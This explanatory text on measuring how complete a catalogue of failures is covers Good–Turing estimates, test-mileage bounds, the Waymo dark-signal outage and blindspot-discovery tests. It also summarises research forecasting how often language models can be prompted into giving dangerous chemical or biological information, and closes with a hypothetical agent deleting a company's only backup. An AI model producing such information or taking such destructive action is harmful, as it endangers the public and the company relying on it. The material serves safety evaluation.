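Even if every entry in a catalogue holds in real use, the next failure may come from an unlisted condition. Completeness is the probability that the next failure fits an existing entry. A catalogue with three entries is 90% complete if those conditions account for nine of every ten future failures. The other 10% come from what ISO 21448 calls Area 3, the hazardous scenarios that engineers don't yet know about.

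Developers can more easily report coverage, the share of cells they have tested in a grid that someone drew up. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) ask whether scenarios collected from driving data cover all relevant aspects of the operational design domain. Coverage is a sensible check on a test plan, but it does not measure completeness. Hawkins's grid for a stop-sign detector has 1,728 combinations of weather, light, obstruction and damage, and a tester who runs them all reaches 100% coverage. But if 30 of the next 100 failures involve stop signs reflected in shop windows, which the grid leaves out, the catalogue is at most 70% complete. Taxonomies of attacks have the same limit, as does the Failure Atlas search, which can find only failures that its 437 attributes describe.

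### Counting the kinds seen once

A company can estimate from its recorded failures how often future ones will be of a new kind. Suppose it has sorted 2,000 failures by kind, and 140 of them are the only one of their kind. If it sets aside one failure at random, the chance that none of the other 1,999 is of the same kind is 140 / 2,000, or 7%. Having 2,000 records instead of 1,999 makes little difference, so about 7% of future failures will be of a new kind. A catalogue with an entry for every recorded kind therefore covers about 93% of future failures.

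Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate. I. J. Good published it in 1953. He and Alan Turing had developed it while breaking German ciphers during the Second World War. Ecologists use similar methods to estimate how many species they have yet to find.

The reasoning can be made exact. If kind *y* makes up a share *p*ᵧ of all failures, the chance that *n* failures include none of that kind is (1 − *p*ᵧ)ⁿ. The chance that the next failure is of a new kind is therefore

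*m*(*n*) = Σ *p*ᵧ(1 − *p*ᵧ)ⁿ,

where the sum runs over all kinds. Now consider *n* + 1 failures. Each of them has a probability *p*ᵧ(1 − *p*ᵧ)ⁿ of being the only one of kind *y*, so the expected number of one-off failures is (*n* + 1) × *m*(*n*). Dividing by *n* + 1 gives *m*(*n*). *Forking* (2026), a paper on overfitting in language models, uses this identity to estimate how often a text will continue in a way that the training data did not contain.

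Any single estimate can still be off by chance. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the average squared error for *n* failures is at most about 0.62/*n*, however the failures are distributed. For 2,000 failures, the typical error is therefore at most 1.8 percentage points, so the true share of new kinds is plausibly anywhere from 3.5% to 10.5%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guaranteed bound that holds for any distribution, but it is much looser. With 95% confidence, it puts the share in this example below about 18%.

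The estimate is least informative when it is very small. If every kind of failure among the 2,000 appeared at least twice, the estimate would be zero, whether the true share was one in a thousand or one in a million. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no method can get the proportions right for every distribution without further assumptions.

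A kind that appears only once or twice in the record is also a weak basis for an entry. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) therefore extends the estimate to situations with fewer than a chosen number of examples. Suppose 90 kinds in the company's record appear exactly twice, accounting for 180 failures. Removing any one of these failures would leave a single example of its kind, so about 180 / 2,000, or 9%, of coming failures will be of a kind that the company has seen only once. Together with failures of new kinds, that makes 16% for which the company has at most one earlier example. A related formula by the statistician Anne Chao estimates a lower bound on the number of kinds still missing, which here is 140² / (2 × 90), or about 109.

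### Storms, repairs and broad labels

The estimate requires failures to be independent. Suppose a company's cars drive in pairs, so that two cars record every unusual event. Every kind of event then appears at least twice, and the estimate falls to zero, although the company has learned nothing more. *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) lists events that can affect many cars in a fleet at once, such as blizzards, clock changes, Halloween costumes and coordinated attacks. Counting each storm once, rather than once for every car caught in it, removes much of the error.

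The completeness percentage also predicts future performance only if future conditions resemble past ones. A new city or a new version of the model can bring new kinds of failure, and successful repairs also change the percentage. Suppose a fleet has 100 failures a month, 93 of known kinds and 7 of new ones. If engineers repair all the known weaknesses, only the 7 remain, and completeness falls from 93% to zero even though the fleet has far fewer failures. A company should therefore report the number of new kinds of failure per kilometre alongside the percentage.

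The hardest requirement is agreement on what counts as a kind. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applied the estimate to short written items, such as criteria for judging a text, and grouped them by the words they shared. When the groups were narrow, nearly every item was its own kind, and the estimated chance that the next item would be a new kind stayed near 100%. A company could get the opposite result by sorting its failures into "poor visibility" and "other". Its catalogue would then be 100% complete by this estimate, but useless. The students in the previous section who described groups of errors often disagreed about what the members had in common, so two careful teams could produce quite different estimates from the same record. Each team would need to settle its definitions before counting, and make them narrow enough for a tester to reproduce the condition.

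### When nothing new turns up

If a failure has probability *p* in each trial, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This equals 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. This rule of three is why the engineers in an earlier example needed 3,000 foggy approaches to show a rate below one in 1,000.

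Testing for rare accidents takes an impractical amount of driving. In 2016, American traffic had about one death per 85 million miles. Koopman, Kane and Black calculate that an automated car would have to drive 255 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher. One death during the test raises the requirement to 403 million miles, and two raise it to 535 million. A change to the car's software may require more driving.

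The rule also gives a direct test of a catalogue. A company can stop adding entries, collect the next 300 failures and check each one against the list. If all 300 fit, fewer than about 1% of failures are of new kinds. Because the entries existed before the failures, nobody could have written them to match. The people who sort the failures must still avoid stretching an entry to cover a doubtful case.

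Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, ask a similar question about kinds of traffic scenario, such as a lane change or another car cutting in. They treat it as a coupon collector's problem, like working out how many packets of football stickers a collector has to buy to complete the set. They add one imaginary, undiscovered kind to the known ones and choose its frequency. A computer then draws scenarios at random until every kind has come up, including the imaginary one, and repeats this many times. The table shows how many scenarios were enough in 95% of the repetitions.

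| Setting | Known kinds | Share of the rarest known kind | Needed if the missing kind is 1 in 1,000 | Needed if it is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, small sample | 15 | 2.5% | 2,991 | 29,966 |
| Motorway, large sample | 45 | 0.3% | 3,001 | 30,312 |
| City, small sample | 6 | 0.19% | 3,063 | 29,988 |
| City, large sample | 30 | 0.01% | 46,007 | 47,876 |

The first three rows nearly match the rule of three, which gives 3,000 and 30,000. The number of known kinds makes hardly any difference, because the collector spends most of the time waiting for the rarest sticker. The last row is higher because some of the known city scenarios are as rare as one in 10,000, and the simulation runs until those appear too. Engineers who have already found these scenarios don't need to find them again, so they still need only about 3,000 scenarios to rule out a missing kind with a frequency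 of one in 1,000.

Hauer and colleagues invented three of the four distributions and took the small city sample from published driving data. They warn that more driving in the flatlands is unlikely to reveal scenarios from the mountains. Their method also concerns scenarios rather than failures, so a car could encounter every kind of lane change on the list and still fail during one because the sun is low.

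A more serious limit is that the method considers one missing kind at a time. Traffic might include 1,000 rare kinds of scenario, each with a frequency of one in 100,000. After 50,000 recorded scenarios, engineers could correctly say that no missing kind is as common as one in 10,000. Yet about 600 kinds would still be missing, and together they would make up 0.6% of traffic. The Good–Turing estimate would show this, because about 300 of the rare kinds would have appeared exactly once, and 300 / 50,000 is also 0.6%.

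### Many rare surprises

Philip Koopman, who works on self-driving vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that rare surprises may together account for much of the risk. In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018), he compares two imaginary worlds in which a car meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles on average. One has 100 kinds of surprise and the other has 100,000. In both, a company drives a billion test miles and repairs every weakness it finds. The last two rows of the table follow from his figures.

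| | Few kinds | Many kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between surprises of one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Average distance between surprises after the repairs | No known limit | 1.01 million miles |
| Surprises during the test | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Share that are the only one of their kind | Almost 0% | About 99% |

In the world with few kinds of surprise, the company sees each kind about ten times and can, with luck, repair them all. In the world with many kinds, it makes 1,000 repairs and the car is only 1% safer. Statisticians call this second distribution heavy-tailed, because its many rare events together make up a large share of the total.

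Koopman suggested only tentatively that real traffic is like this. A company can investigate with its own records, since the last row shows that they would look very different in the two worlds. If most surprises keep recurring, the tail is light enough for repairs to help, but a longer catalogue will do little for safety if nearly all of them occur only once.

The example also assumes that every surprise needs its own repair. A trained model may handle many unusual objects after learning from a few, so 100,000 surprises could come from far fewer weaknesses. Repairing the teddy-bear slice in an earlier section slightly improved accuracy on overlapping slices but lowered it on unrelated ones. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman argues that retraining may fail to fix even a known case and that companies have in effect accepted this by employing remote assistants, people whom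 a car can contact for help. They can handle conditions that nobody has listed, provided the car detects that it needs help and someone is free to answer.

### Dark signals in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had prepared for dark signals. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat them as four-way stops, where drivers take turns, and sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. This approach had worked in smaller power cuts, and the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

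Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator in a filing that the first signals failed around noon and that its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose well above normal, answers took longer, and some cars stood waiting at intersections. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that count under the regulator's rules as needing outside help, though some had other causes, such as congestion. In over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself.

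The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this is probably the number of stops, since only 829 vehicles were in the area. It also reports that people had to retrieve vehicles in at least 63 cases and that at least three Waymo vehicles hindered emergency services. They delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters at two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut.

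A simple queue shows how a known condition can become dangerous. Suppose ten assistants each need 30 seconds per request, so that together they can answer 20 a minute. At 15 requests a minute, most cars wait only briefly. At 30, the queue grows by ten cars every minute, and after 20 minutes a car that asks for help has to wait ten minutes for an answer. (These figures are invented. Waymo declined to tell the city how many assistants it has for each vehicle.)

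Koopman, quoted in Fortune (2025), called the event an "operational management failure" and apparently not a failure of the cars' software. An entry for "dark traffic signal" would have been correct but too narrow, because the triggering condition included the number of cars that needed help at once. Thousands of safe crossings in small power cuts would have given a reassuring bound under the rule of three, but that evening each car's wait depended on all the others. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) also noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to resolve for a system that treats each vehicle separately.

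Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also now mark a region as having a power cut, so that cars there send fewer requests for help. These changes address the number of requests as well as the signals.

### Planting weaknesses and counting the finds

Estimates from failure records depend on assumptions that are hard to check. Researchers can measure completeness directly if they build a model with known weaknesses and count how many of them a search finds. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) created a test of this kind, called SpotCheck, in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*.

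SpotCheck generates pictures of simple shapes and trains a network to detect whether a picture contains a square. To plant a weakness, it chooses a combination of features, such as a square together with a striped circle, and gives every training picture with that combination the wrong label. The network learns to be wrong on those pictures and right on nearly all others, so the researchers know all its weaknesses. They made 100 such networks, each with one to three weaknesses, and ran four slice discovery programs on them, including their own, PlaneSpot.

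Each program could return up to ten groups of pictures. To judge whether a program had found a weakness, the researchers took the groups in which at least 80% of the pictures belonged to that weakness. The weakness counted as found if those groups together contained at least 80% of its pictures. The researchers then repeated the experiment with real photographs, lowering both thresholds to 50%. The network now had to detect animals, and the planted weaknesses were conditions such as "zebras" or "elephants with people".

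| Program | Weaknesses found, simple shapes | Weaknesses found, photographs | Groups matching no weakness, shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% | 2% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% | 9% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% | 7% |
| Barlow | 43% | 9% | 3% |

Even with the easier thresholds, the best program missed about half the planted weaknesses in photographs. With both photographs and shapes, the programs generally found a smaller share of the weaknesses when a network had more of them. Many of the misses with shapes happened because a program merged several weaknesses into one group. An engineer who looked at such a group might notice one weakness and overlook the others.

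With photographs, all four programs were worse at finding narrow weaknesses than broad ones, and with shapes, all but Spotlight were. Triggering conditions tend to be narrow because they combine several features, so a catalogue of hazards is more likely to miss them. The type of feature also mattered with shapes, where all four programs did worse when the weakness depended on whether the square was in the upper half of the picture. PlaneSpot and Spotlight, which use the tested network's own representation of the images, were less sensitive to the type of feature than Domino and Barlow, which use another model's.

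These figures may still be too favourable for a real detector. In the shape experiments the network was wrong on almost every picture with a planted weakness, whereas a natural weakness might raise the error rate only from 5% to 20%. A real detector may also have far more than three weaknesses. Plumb and colleagues say it is an open question whether weaknesses planted with wrong labels differ from natural ones. The photograph results are also harder to interpret, because those networks probably had natural weaknesses that nobody had listed.

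### Forecasting rare answers from language models

A developer may test a language model on 1,000 prompts and then release it to people who send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates how a model will respond to the most dangerous prompt in a much larger set than the one tested. The method relies on the fact that a prompt that fails to produce a harmful answer once may occasionally produce one when repeated. The probability that it does so on any one try is its elicitation probability.

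The method measures this probability for every test prompt and looks at how the highest values grow with the number of prompts. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in *n* reaches. Jones and colleagues found that, for large *n*, it roughly follows

−log *Q*(*n*) = *c* × *n*^(−*k*),

where *c* and *k* are constants. They estimate the constants from the ten most dangerous test prompts and then calculate *Q* for a larger *n*. The next table gives an invented example.

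| Number of prompts, *n* | *Q*(*n*) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | Measured |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | Measured |
| 10,000 | 10^(−2.67), or 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10^(−1.78), or 1.7% | Forecast |

The exponent shrank by a third between the two measurements, from 6 to 4, and under the formula it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The worst of 1,000 prompts succeeds about once in 10,000 attempts, and the worst of 100,000 is forecast to succeed about once in 60.

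The researchers tested such forecasts on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using versions of Claude from 2024. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast how bad the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts would be. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the prompts was off by a factor of about 250. Forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the truth in 86% of cases.

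A 50-fold difference between the forecast and true probability may not matter if both are tiny, and on average the two differed by less than two percentage points. Underestimates are more worrying than overestimates, and 34% of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular sentence. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

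Many weak prompts can also be dangerous together. If users send *n* prompts once each, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *pₙ*),

where *pᵢ* is the elicitation probability of prompt *i*. With 100,000 prompts that each succeed once in 100,000 attempts, the chance is 63%, although a tester who tried any one of them a hundred times would probably see nothing wrong.

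This method complements the Good–Turing estimate. It can forecast harm from prompts nobody has written yet, but only for a behaviour someone already thought to look for, so it will not reveal that the catalogue is missing a whole category. It also requires test prompts to come from the same source as later ones. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the source changes, and they acknowledge that attackers may adapt. Their forecasts covered at most about a thousand times as many prompts as their samples, so it is uncertain how well the formula works for billions of prompts.

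### How many new entries are too many

A company could reply that its catalogue does not have to be complete as long as monitoring adds new entries quickly. ISO 21448 already requires monitoring after release, under Clause 13. Koopman, Kane and Black consider a version of this argument, in which a company investigates near misses and repairs the cause before a similar event hurts someone. Whether it works depends on how often new kinds of failure appear and how much harm they do before the repair. Let *N* be the number of new kinds per kilometre, *h* the share of their occurrences that injure someone seriously, and *r* the average number of repeats before a repair takes effect. The argument holds if

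*N* × *h* × (1 + *r*) ≤ *A*,

where *A* is the rate of serious injuries that the company has decided to accept from unlisted conditions.

Suppose *A* is one injury per 100 million kilometres and 2% of occurrences injure someone. If repairs always arrive before the first repeat, the company can tolerate one new kind per 2 million kilometres. A fleet that drives 10 million kilometres a month could then add up to five entries a month to the catalogue. If each new kind happens once more before the repair, the limit falls to two or three a month. By the rule of three, 6 million kilometres without any new kind would show with 95% confidence that the fleet meets the limit of one per 2 million kilometres. Testing the injury rate directly would take 300 million kilometres without an injury.

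The saving depends on the 2%, which the company can estimate only from failures it has already seen. Koopman, Kane and Black similarly warn about predicting deaths from minor crashes, since automated cars may have a different mixture of accidents from human drivers. The count of new kinds may also be too low. If monitoring detects only half of them, the true *N* is twice as high, and a fall in new entries could mean that staff have stopped reporting near misses. The company could check by staging unusual events on a test track and counting how many its monitoring detects.

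Fast repairs reduce *r*, but they reduce *N* only if the repaired conditions would otherwise have caused many of the later failures. In Koopman's world with 100,000 kinds of surprise, *r* is almost zero anyway, and *N* hardly falls even after a thousand repairs. If *N* starts too high, it will stay too high, however quickly engineers work. A company whose rate exceeds the limit therefore needs to show that new entries per kilometre are falling fast enough to bring the rate below the limit, and to restrict where or how its cars drive until then.

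In the San Francisco power cut, by contrast, one condition repeated hundreds of times before anyone could change the software. Koopman, Kane and Black say that an argument from monitoring has to address such correlated events. An average *r* from ordinary months would not account for them. The company also needs a way to limit the damage within minutes, such as an alert that stops new trips when requests for help surge.

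For language-model agents, *h* can vary greatly with the permissions a company grants. A wrong answer in a draft may do no harm, and monitoring can catch it before anyone relies on it. An agent that deletes a company's only backup does the full damage the first time, so *h* is close to 1 and the tolerable rate of new kinds is no higher than the accepted rate of such losses. It is safer to withhold permission to delete backups than to wait for the first such failure to appear in the catalogue.
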